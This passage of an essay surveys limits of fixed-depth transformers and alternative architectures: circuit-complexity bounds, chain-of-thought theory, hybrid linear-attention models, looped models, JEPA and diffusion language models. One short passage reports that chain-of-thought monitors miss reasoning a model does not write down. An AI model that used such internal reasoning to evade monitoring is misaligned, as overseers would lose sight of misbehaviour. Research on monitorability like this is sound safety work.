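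Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the Titans design because no official code was available. The memory generally helped. But when they froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory on new text, scores barely changed over 50 passes through the data, and then slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen parts could not properly use what the memory had learned. Their models were small and guessed only about 5 or 6 percent of hidden words correctly, so larger ones might do better.

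In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) try to make such learning last longer. They compare today's language models to people with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every new token, but the weights that store long-term knowledge do not change after training. Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt quickly but forget quickly. When a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it and help restore it.

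One test resembles an employee who moves from water damage to fire claims and must not forget the first job. Models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their input. When an ordinary model learned one language after the other, its performance dropped to little more than it could manage from pretraining alone. A model called Hope, with three extra levels of memory, almost matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately.

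Two languages are still far less than six months of work. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues also write that forgetting is not "solved" in general. They see it as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new. *CLaaS* cites a 2025 finding by Luo and colleagues that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, even though larger networks have more capacity. If that also holds for the largest models, scaling alone would make continual learning harder.

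## What a transformer of fixed depth can compute

Because a model has a fixed number of layers, Byrnes doubted that it could learn linear algebra from its input. He had first raised that limit in 2020 in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, where he pointed out that people can often do better by thinking longer. Someone who stares at a picture of a camouflaged animal for a minute, for example, may suddenly see it. But GPT-3 puts every token through the same 96 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. Byrnes argued that if the network imitates roughly the first tenth of a second of a brain's search for an explanation, it can never do the equivalent of a longer search.

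Byrnes also worried, with less confidence, that a transformer would be imitating a different kind of computation, and that the imitation would fail in unusual cases. His example of a slow imitation was tree search, in which a program looks ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. DeepMind's engineers wrote tree search into AlphaZero by hand. A general-purpose network that learned tree search in training would run on a chip that does many multiplications at once. The network would have to use those multiplications to imitate a step-by-step computer, and then use that computer to imitate a search that could have run in parallel. He guessed that this might be a million times slower than the engineers' version.

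Gwern objected in the comments that networks can plan without this detour. A design called TreeQN builds a search tree inside the network, and nothing suggests it runs a million times slower. He also expected a larger network without search to match a smaller one with it, since he thought the network already accounted for most of the performance. Another commenter disagreed because AlphaGo Zero was not very strong without search.

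Byrnes then narrowed his claim. He had written that some kinds of information processing are exorbitantly slow on any deep neural network. He now wrote that any specific design, such as a GPT-like transformer, is exorbitantly slow at some kinds of processing. The new claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether AGI needs any of those kinds of processing.

### One pass through the network

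The limit on thinking time has a precise counterpart in the theory of computation. When a model answers immediately, its input goes through the layers once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies within a class of problems called TC0.

TC0 is a class of problems that circuits made of simple gates can solve. Each gate reads any number of yes-or-no signals and counts the yeses. One gate might output yes if it counts at least four, and another if it counts at most three. The gates sit in layers, and each layer reads the results of earlier ones. A problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it at every input length with the same number of layers, while the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Problems in TC0 include adding, multiplying and dividing long numbers.

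Transformers resemble these circuits because they process all positions in a text at the same time, one layer after another. This parallelism also makes them efficient to train on modern chips. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and call this a potential weakness of the scaling approach.

Their proof assumes that each number inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is 11, so a small multiple of it covers the 16 or 32 bits that real models use. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) proves that the same limit on what a transformer can compute holds at far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

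*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose precision stays fixed as the input grows and which round after every addition, as real chips do. These networks can do even less, and on long enough inputs they cannot tell in one pass whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. This result doesn't rest on any unproven assumption.

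### Tracking five cups

Many of the other limits do rest on one. Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 1 and 2 | E C A D B |

To find the row after a thousand swaps, a person would keep the current row in mind and update it a thousand times. Counting how often each swap occurred won't work, because the same swaps in a different order usually lead to a different row.

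A large team can work faster. Any two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the row, and any two successive rearrangements also combine into one. For a thousand swaps, 500 people can each combine a pair, then 250 can combine the results, and so on for ten rounds. A million swaps take twenty rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a TC0 circuit must use the same number of layers for every input length.

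NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. It includes everything in TC0. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be turned into a question about tracking five cups through a series of swaps. A fixed number of layers is enough for four cups. If it were also enough for five, it would be enough for all of NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ. If so, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass, whatever its weights.

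The theorem's limit applies to arbitrarily many swaps, but a large model may have enough layers for any number that fits in its input. If each round of combining takes three layers, GPT-3's 96 layers are enough for 32 rounds, or about four billion swaps, far more than its input can hold. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short. The theorem is therefore probably not the reason if a large model loses track of the cups after 50 swaps.

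### Is the conjecture still open?

The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ appears to be still open as of December 2026, although AI systems solved hundreds of other open problems that year. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described it as widely believed but unproven. In March, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on a ten-year-old lower bound for threshold circuits, but only for circuits with two layers.

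OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none helps with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, calls it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far, but says it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1. None of the 48 latest reports listed in late November by ECCC (2026), an online archive for the field, announces a separation.

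Existing results are far from proving the conjecture. In the best known lower bound, a threshold circuit with *d* layers needs roughly n^(1 + 2.41^−d) wires to solve a problem like the five cups, where n is the input length. With five layers the exponent is about 1.012, so the bound rules out little more than circuits with one wire per input. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that the conjecture would follow if the same bound were proved with 2.41 replaced by numbers arbitrarily close to 1.

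Wide belief in a conjecture is also less reassuring than it was a year ago. Researchers had long relied on the exponential-time hypothesis that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that many estimates of how hard other problems are depended on it. Those estimates may still be right, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

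If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be the same, the five-cup example would fail, but other limits might still hold. One depends on TC0 being smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input length. If TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer can work out in one pass everything that follows from an arbitrarily long list of if-then rules. Assuming that TC0 is smaller than P is safer than assuming that it is smaller than NC1, because P contains all of NC1.

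### Why writing steps down helps

A model can get past the limit on a single pass by reading its own output. Each token it writes enters the first layer on the next pass and goes through every layer again. In the cup problem, the model can write down the row after each swap. Each pass then only has to apply one swap to the most recent row, so a thousand swaps take a thousand short updates.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any circuit with T gates, however deep, some transformer with a fixed number of layers gives the same answer after about T written steps. At each step, attention fetches the two values the next gate needs. The rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the codes that mark each position, so each input length needs a different network.

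In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) avoid this by having a single transformer simulate a general-purpose computer, writing one step for each step the computer takes. They had to modify the standard design slightly. The table shows how their transformers' computational power grows with the number of written steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
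|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that need a working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups |
| About n² | Also whether a network of one-way roads connects two towns |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. If the model writes ten zeros or ones, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have produced, so it needs hardly any extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

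Chain of thought might also help simply because worked steps in the training data give the model more information about the task. Li and colleagues tested this on small transformers with the five-item problem. They gave two groups of models the same intermediate results as training targets. One group could read earlier results when predicting the next, while the other had to work out each result from the original input. The first group solved the task, but most models in the second scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from one to five.

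Similarly, Jason Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that a model prompted to write a row of dots in place of a chain of thought did no better than when it answered at once. The dots give the network more positions to work with in parallel, but they don't carry any results back to the first layer.

Byrnes objected to this use of the page as a scratchpad after a commenter on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* noted in 2020 that GPT-3 could solve some problems by talking them through. He replied that after a model writes down a new idea, it might need 30 layers on the next pass just to recover the idea from the words, which might leave too few layers to build on it. Recovering the row of cups takes little computation, because the row is one of only 120 arrangements and fits into five letters. It could take much more to recover the ideas in Byrnes's example, a gadget whose inventor has to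 grasp 500 insights that depend on one another. The theorems guarantee that a chain of simple steps exists for any problem in P, but the chain could be extremely long.

### Impossible, hard to learn or too expensive

When people say that a transformer "can't" do something, they may mean that no choice of weights would make it work. The odd-or-even result for networks of constant precision is a limit of this kind, and so is the five-cup result if the conjecture is true. Neither training nor more data can overcome such a limit.

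They may also mean that suitable weights exist but gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights used in training, doesn't find them. Li and colleagues trained transformers to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a prime below 1,000. The remainders soon start to repeat, so the answer can be found without doing every squaring in turn. For example, starting from 3 and dividing by 7 gives 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on, so the answer depends only on whether the number of squarings is odd or even. In principle, a network could count the squarings and look up the answer, all within TC0. Their transformers were still difficult to train on the task without a chain of thought.

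Training can fail to find a function that a transformer could compute in one pass. Suppose the input is 100 zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether an unknown 20 of them include an odd number of ones. A network that uses 19 of the right positions and misses the last is correct half the time, no better than guessing. Training therefore provides no signal that the network is close, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of positions. If the training data includes the running result after each of the 20 positions, the model can find them one at a time, from at most 100 candidates each. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) explains the value of chain of thought this way, as letting a model learn from fewer examples.

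Reinforcement learning can sometimes find useful steps that nobody wrote out. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* argues that rewarding correct final answers can be enough to produce these steps, but only with the right training data. This fits DeepSeek's training, in which a model learned nothing from a question it never answered correctly.

Finally, a transformer may be able to do a task but take impractically long. Suppose a list of one-way roads takes up 10,000 tokens, and the question is whether a driver can get from one town to another. The method in Merrill and Sabharwal needs on the order of n² written steps for an input of n tokens, or 100 million tokens here. At 100 tokens per second, that would take more than 11 days. An ordinary program would need well under a second. Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large transformer are likely to be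 impractical.

A model might find a much shorter chain than the one in the proof. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, mentions recent work on how short such chains can be for various natural problems. Byrnes's tree-search argument was also about the amount of computation required, and it largely doesn't apply to a model that can run code, because the model can leave the search to a program.

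### Reasoning without writing anything down

The theorems don't show how much a real model can work out before it writes anything. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer sequences of dependent steps. We would expect this of a network with limited depth, although errors that build up from step to step could produce the same pattern.

Pretraining seems to have extended how much models can reason without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. It matters to OpenAI because a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought will miss reasoning that the model never writes down. According to the company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour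 much more effectively than watching only the model's actions and answers.

This supports scaling alone more than anything in the theory does, because it suggests that better pretraining increases how much a model can do in one pass. One possible explanation is that developers often add layers when they enlarge a model, and in the cup problem each additional round of combining doubles the number of swaps a network can handle. Better training may also lead a network to use its existing layers more efficiently, or to memorize results that it would otherwise have to work out. None of this contradicts the theorems, which show only that for any given network, some inputs are too long.

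### One query or a loop

When GPT-3 was scored on multiple-choice questions in 2020, it could not write anything before answering. Even so, poor learning or poor querying is a more likely cause of the flat curves than a lack of depth. Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences doesn't seem to require a long series of dependent steps. Addition, which GPT-3 usually got wrong with five digits, is well within TC0.

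The theory limits what an AGI component can compute if it has to answer in one pass, but large models may rarely reach that limit on inputs of ordinary length. A transformer of fixed depth can in principle solve any problem in P if it runs in a loop. The loop only has to add each new token to the input and run the network again. A pretrained model already does this when it writes text, so prompting it to write out its steps lets it carry out long computations.

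Limited depth is therefore a good reason to query a transformer repeatedly, but a weak reason to use a different kind of model, which is nostalgebraist's other option. Some designs get more steps another way, by repeating their layers internally before producing any output.

The theorems assume the network carries out every step correctly, whereas a real model makes small errors that compound over a long chain. A loop can provide as many steps as a problem needs, but the model still needs training or a checker to make each step reliable.

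## Architectures other than the standard transformer

Nostalgebraist's other option is a model that is not a transformer. The computing resources that long inputs require and the difficulty of learning after release may be better reasons to try it than fixed depth. Many newer models have labels such as "post-transformer", but most of them still contain attention, so the labels show little about how much these models differ from transformers.

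A standard transformer uses attention in every layer, runs each layer once per token, and learns by predicting the next token. Even GPT-3 was not quite standard, because half of its layers used a sparse form of attention. In this section, a non-transformer is a model with no attention at all, and a hybrid mixes attention layers with layers of another kind.

| What the design changes | Examples | Attention inside? |
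|---|---|---|
| How the model stores what it has read | Mamba | No |
| | Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 | In about a quarter of the layers |
| How often the layers run | Looped transformers, Hierarchical Reasoning Model, Tiny Recursive Model | Usually |
| What the model learns to predict | Joint-embedding world models, diffusion language models | Usually |
| Whether there is a neural network | AlexNot | No |

To replace the transformer, a new architecture should outperform a transformer trained with the same amount of computation, on a broad range of tasks and at the size of a leading model. An architecture that fails this test may still be useful as a separate component alongside the language model.

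### A memory that does not grow

For every token, an attention layer stores a key, which serves as an address, and a value, which holds the content. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with all the stored keys and blends the values whose keys match best. Because the layer keeps every key and value, its memory use and the work for each new token grow with the length of the text.

State-space models such as Mamba, and the closely related linear-attention models, keep a state of fixed size and rewrite it at every token. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the update for a widely used version called Gated DeltaNet. S is the state, a square or rectangular table of numbers, k is the new token's key and v its value:

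1. Fade the old state: S′ = α S.
2. Look up what the state already holds under this key, and find the error: e = v − S′ᵀk.
3. Write a correction: S_new = S′ + β k eᵀ.
4. Answer the current query q from the new state: y = S_newᵀ q.

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, for each token. Suppose values are single numbers, the state returns 4 for some key, and a new token pairs that key with 10. Without fading, the error is 6, so the state afterwards returns 7 if β is 0.5 and nearly 10 if β is close to 1. The simplest linear attention only adds the new value to the old one, so it would return 14.

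The weakness is that correcting the value returned for one key can also change the values returned for others. If another key overlaps with this one by 0.3, a full correction of 6 also shifts the other key's value by 1.8. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that each state in Qwen3.5 is a table of 128 by 128 numbers. At most 128 keys can fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping, so in a long text, new corrections inevitably distort some of what the state stored earlier.

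In return, the memory savings are very large. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the memory that one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs after processing 32,768 tokens.

| Type of layer | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 512 MiB |
| Full attention with keys and values shared between heads | 128 MiB |
| Attention to the nearest 4,096 tokens only | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB |

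Doubling the length of the text doubles the figures in the top two rows and does not change the others. The number of comparisons grows faster than the text. Full attention over 32,768 tokens compares about 537 million pairs. A million tokens is 31 times as much text but requires about 500 billion comparisons, more than 900 times as many. Gated DeltaNet makes one update per token regardless of the text's length.

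### What a fixed memory loses

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) gave language models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. They compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same dataset. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

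The Mamba models generally had slightly lower loss than transformers of the same size, but this did not give them the ability to look up an exact item in a long list. The reason is probably that ordinary text seldom requires such lookups, so failing at them hardly affects the average loss. This result is a small but clear example of the gap between loss and ability that nostalgebraist had pointed out.

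A model with a fixed-size memory must forget some of a long enough text. A memory of b bits can be in at most 2^b states, while L random tokens from a vocabulary of D can form D^L texts, so copying every such text exactly requires b to be at least L log₂ D. But one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 553,000 numbers of 16 bits each, in principle enough for over half a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The large Mamba models also had enough room, in theory, for passages that they failed to copy, but had trouble learning to use it. When Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to copy strings, the best fixed-memory model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers.

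The order of the task matters too. In another test on small models, where the item to look up came before the text instead of after it, the fixed-memory models performed perfectly on texts longer than any they had trained on, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. This helps only with some jobs, since an agent often can't know in advance which detail of a long file it will need.

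In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that S4 and Mamba, two common state-space designs, can solve only problems in TC0 with a fixed number of layers, as is true of transformers. This makes them poorly suited to following five cups through a series of swaps, even though their state changes at every token. The limit arises because both designs restrict how a token may change the state so that a chip can process many tokens at once in training. An old-fashioned recurrent network, which processes one token at a time, learned the task with a single layer.

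A small change removes the limit, as an example with two cups shows. Suppose the state holds two numbers, a and b, one for each position. The Gated DeltaNet update multiplies this pair by I − c k kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k can be (1, −1)/√2. With that k, setting c = 2 swaps the numbers, turning (a, b) into (b, a). Setting c = 1 replaces both numbers with (a + b)/2, so the state no longer distinguishes the cups.

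In the ordinary version, c is β, which stays below 1. Merrill, Li and colleagues doubled c for Olmo Hybrid. They note that c is not doubled in Qwen3.5 or in Kimi Linear, the forerunner of Kimi K3. The update in Qwen3.8-Next doesn't double it either. Since the Qwen models do well without the change, better state tracking can't be the main reason large developers have adopted these layers.

### Hybrids at large scale

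Jelassi and colleagues recommended adding something like attention to a state-space model. They pointed out that people have very poor memories for long sequences but can translate whole novels if they can look back at the text. Large developers now follow that advice. A quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5 use full attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid of Mamba and attention with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token.

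Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the largest hybrid with public weights, at 2.8 trillion parameters. It has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In its successor, K3.1 Pro, those 24 layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to.

Pure recurrent language models have stayed much smaller. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts Mamba and its relatives below 15 billion parameters. Since models without attention have not been built at the scale the test requires, it is more useful to ask whether hybrids pass it.

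Olmo Hybrid provides one of the closest comparisons with a standard transformer. In Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, three of every four layers attend only to nearby tokens. Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced those layers in Olmo 3's design with Gated DeltaNet layers and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, with 49 percent fewer tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer. The two models needed about the same computation per token, so the hybrid also saved computation in similar proportions.

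The later scores also favour the hybrid, but differences in training make the comparison less reliable. After pretraining, the hybrid scored 17.1 percent on code and the transformer 19.6. The hybrid was slightly better after the next stage of training, for which the researchers had filtered the data a little and doubled the number of examples per update. On a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 percent and the transformer 70.9. When the researchers extended both models to long inputs by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so more than half of its 14-point lead came from a better extension method.

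Qwen's comparison used models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Qwen trained each one on 480 billion tokens, and the models differed from one another in three of every four layers.

| What the three layers were | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.87 |
| Attention to the nearest 128 tokens | 51.15 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 53.81 |

Gated DeltaNet beat full attention on eight of the nine tests, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, other languages and code. Restricting attention to nearby tokens, without any recurrent memory, produced about a third of the gain (middle row). The Qwen team warns that the results don't isolate what caused each improvement. It also gives only one score per design, so it is hard to judge how much of the gain is due to chance.

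Another developer, MiniMax, tried hybrids at large scale and then returned to full attention. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* says that MiniMax's earlier hybrid looked as good as full attention on the leaderboards at the time, but proved weaker at larger scale at reasoning that links several facts. According to LMSYS (2025), MiniMax also had practical problems with linear attention, which is more sensitive to rounding and doesn't easily support the usual methods of reusing computation between requests. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that the company's next model would use sparse attention, so MiniMax was still looking for efficiency gains, but within attention.

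MiniMax's experience fits a theorem in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) about chains of lookups, such as finding a person's teacher, then that teacher's employer, then the employer's home town. On such chains, even exponentially more linear layers add little to what a few full-attention layers can do. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some other problems, related to running code, that neither kind of layer can solve by itself.

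Some evidence also suggests that the advantage shrinks with size. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compares small models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was lower than attention's by 2.79 at a width of 128 numbers per token, 2.55 at 256 and 1.12 at 512. At 1,024, attention's was lower by 0.10. The gains at 7 and 25 billion parameters show that the advantage need not shrink when the two are mixed, but nobody has published a like-for-like comparison at the size of a leading model.

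Kimi K3's reported results don't isolate the effect of linear attention, because the models being compared differ in too many other ways. According to the developer's site (Kimi, 2026), K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and its changes together, including new training data and methods, made scaling about 2.5 times more efficient than for the previous Kimi model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the layer designs of their leading models, so some of those may also be hybrids.

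Hybrids come closest to passing the test. If they pass, they will replace the transformer, but the result will still be a language model that learns from the same text by predicting the next token, and a controller will have to query it in the same ways. Kimi warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the harness fails to return its earlier reasoning. The same kind of omission hurt GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A cheaper layer lets a developer buy more scale for the same money, so it helps Gwern's side of the 2020 argument at least as much as nostalgebraist's.

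### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding weights, and it lets the model do more computation on a problem without generating intermediate steps as text. If the number of loops grows with the length of the input, the limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute no longer applies.

In 2025 a team led by researchers at ByteDance trained looped language models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. One with 2.6 billion parameters and four passes through its layers matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion. The model therefore saves much more memory than computation, and it isn't clearly better than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of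 computation.

Much smaller looped networks have attracted more attention because of their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3 percent with only 27 million parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), scored 45 percent with 7 million parameters, and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many parameters as TRM.

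TRM works as follows:

1. It starts with the question, a first guess at the answer, and a block of numbers that serves as scratch notes.
2. A small network updates the notes several times, using the question, the current answer and the notes themselves.
3. The same network revises the answer, using the notes.
4. The model repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

A two-layer network that updates the notes six times per round applies 14 layers per round, or 224 over 16 rounds.

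HRM has a slow module that plans and a fast one that works out details, a design loosely modelled on the brain. In August 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation found that this design contributed less to HRM's accuracy than repeated refinement did, although HRM's inventors had credited the design. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary network lowered accuracy only from 39.0 to 35.7 percent, while cutting the many rounds of refinement to one lowered it to 19 percent. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes that later analyses attribute HRM's gains largely to the repetition rather than the hierarchy. In both HRM and TRM, the repeated part is made of transformer blocks.

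*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) finds that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle adds about 11 percentage points to a trained TRM's score. TRM also receives a label identifying each puzzle, and it solved none when the label was blank or random. It reached most of its final accuracy in the first round, so repeating the computation may matter more in training than in use.

The labels work because HRM and TRM train on the solved examples that come with the test puzzles. This is closer to test-time training than to a general solver that reads a new puzzle and answers it. Nobody has shown that a network of this size can hold a conversation or write a program, and 7 million parameters leave little room for knowledge of the world. For now, a recursive network could work alongside a language model as a low-compute specialist that something else trains for one family of puzzles.

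### Pathway and Core Automation

Two companies say they are building successors to the transformer. One is Pathway, whose slogan is "Intelligence with no ceiling". In the interview *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, calls transformers "naturally ill-suited" to handling time and learning from experience.

The published evidence is more modest. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pathway model with 150 million parameters that combines a recurrent memory with repeated computation. The model updates its memory from a puzzle's solved examples, then works on the answer internally for several rounds. Unlike TRM, it was not trained on the test puzzles' examples and gets no labels. It solved 118 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5 percent, at a hardware cost of $0.0007 each. The cheapest setting of OpenAI's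 GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2 percent at about 11 times that figure, based on the price to customers after a price cut.

In follow-up tests, BDH-CQ copied a pattern to more places than its examples had shown, with no errors in 48 trials. When it had to sort coloured bars by height, it succeeded almost every time with five bars but only once in 24 trials with eight. On another set with eight bars, it got none of 24 right when the examples all had fewer bars, and 13 right when one example had eight. Engdahl and colleagues keep the exact update rules secret, and the outside auditors who confirmed the main score are also co-authors. The puzzles involve no language, so BDH-CQ has not yet been tried on the broad part of the test.

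Core Automation is at an earlier stage. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to work on models that learn from failure, founded it to develop architectures that scale better than transformers and learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. The company also intends to automate its own research, presumably using transformer models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports the company's goals but no measurements.

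### Predicting a summary of the future

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that predicting text will not give a machine an understanding of the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build AI on what he calls joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPA. Such a model predicts a summary of what it can't see:

1. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, E(x).
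2. A second network, the predictor P, uses them to guess the numbers that the encoder would produce for the hidden part, y.
3. Training reduces the distance between the two, ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖.

In a video of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A model that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on the leaves, while an encoder can leave them out. But the encoder could also reduce the prediction error to zero by producing the same numbers for every video. Researchers prevent this in various ways, such as computing the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

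Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict the effects of the arm's movements. The system gets a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to test sequences of movements, and makes the first movement of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, then plans again. In laboratories not included in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent.

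LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues published in March 2026, learns directly from pixels. It has about 15 million parameters, trains on one processor in a few hours, and plans much faster than larger systems in simulated control tasks. VL-JEPA, from December 2025, is closer to a language model. It learns to predict a numerical summary of text describing a picture or video, and a small decoder turns the summary into words when needed. It had half as many trainable parameters as a model trained to predict the words themselves, but did better with the same image encoder and training data.

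That is the closest to an equal comparison, but it covers only describing and classifying what a camera sees, and there is nothing comparable for programming, mathematics or long documents. LeCun intends JEPA to replace language models as the central component, but the results so far suit a component that works alongside one. Meta's own researchers connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about videos. In Leo Gao's 2020 sketch, a search program used a language model to predict the result of each action. A JEPA model could make those predictions for a robot arm, while the language model handled whatever people have written down. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, so its success would be much stronger evidence against next-token prediction than against the transformer.

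### Filling in text out of order

A diffusion language model also changes the task but usually keeps the transformer network. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all, and the model learns to restore the hidden ones. To write an answer of 1,000 tokens, the model begins with 1,000 blanks. It guesses all of them at once, keeps the guesses it is most confident about, blanks the others again, and repeats.

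If the model settles 20 tokens per round, the answer takes 50 passes through the network, while an ordinary model needs 1,000. Each pass takes more computation because it covers the whole answer, but chips handle that kind of parallel work well. The drawback is that the model has only 50 chances to build on its own earlier results, and hard problems may need more sequential steps.

In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. It did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size on many standard tests. They also trained diffusion models and ordinary models on the same data, using up to 10²³ operations for each model, roughly a third of the computation used to train GPT-3. The two kinds scaled about equally well on six tasks. The same year, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models outperform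 ordinary ones when text is scarce and the models train on it many times, given enough computation. That could become important if developers run out of new text.

Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury, and said the first ones were built on transformers. ARC Prize lists Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, from October 2026, at 88.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released the same month, scored 89.0 and 61.3 percent, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 98.5 and 91.3 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computation each model took to train. Diffusion models do the same job as other language models, so they would be a replacement for them, and the best reason to switch at present is speed.

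### Solving puzzles with no neural network

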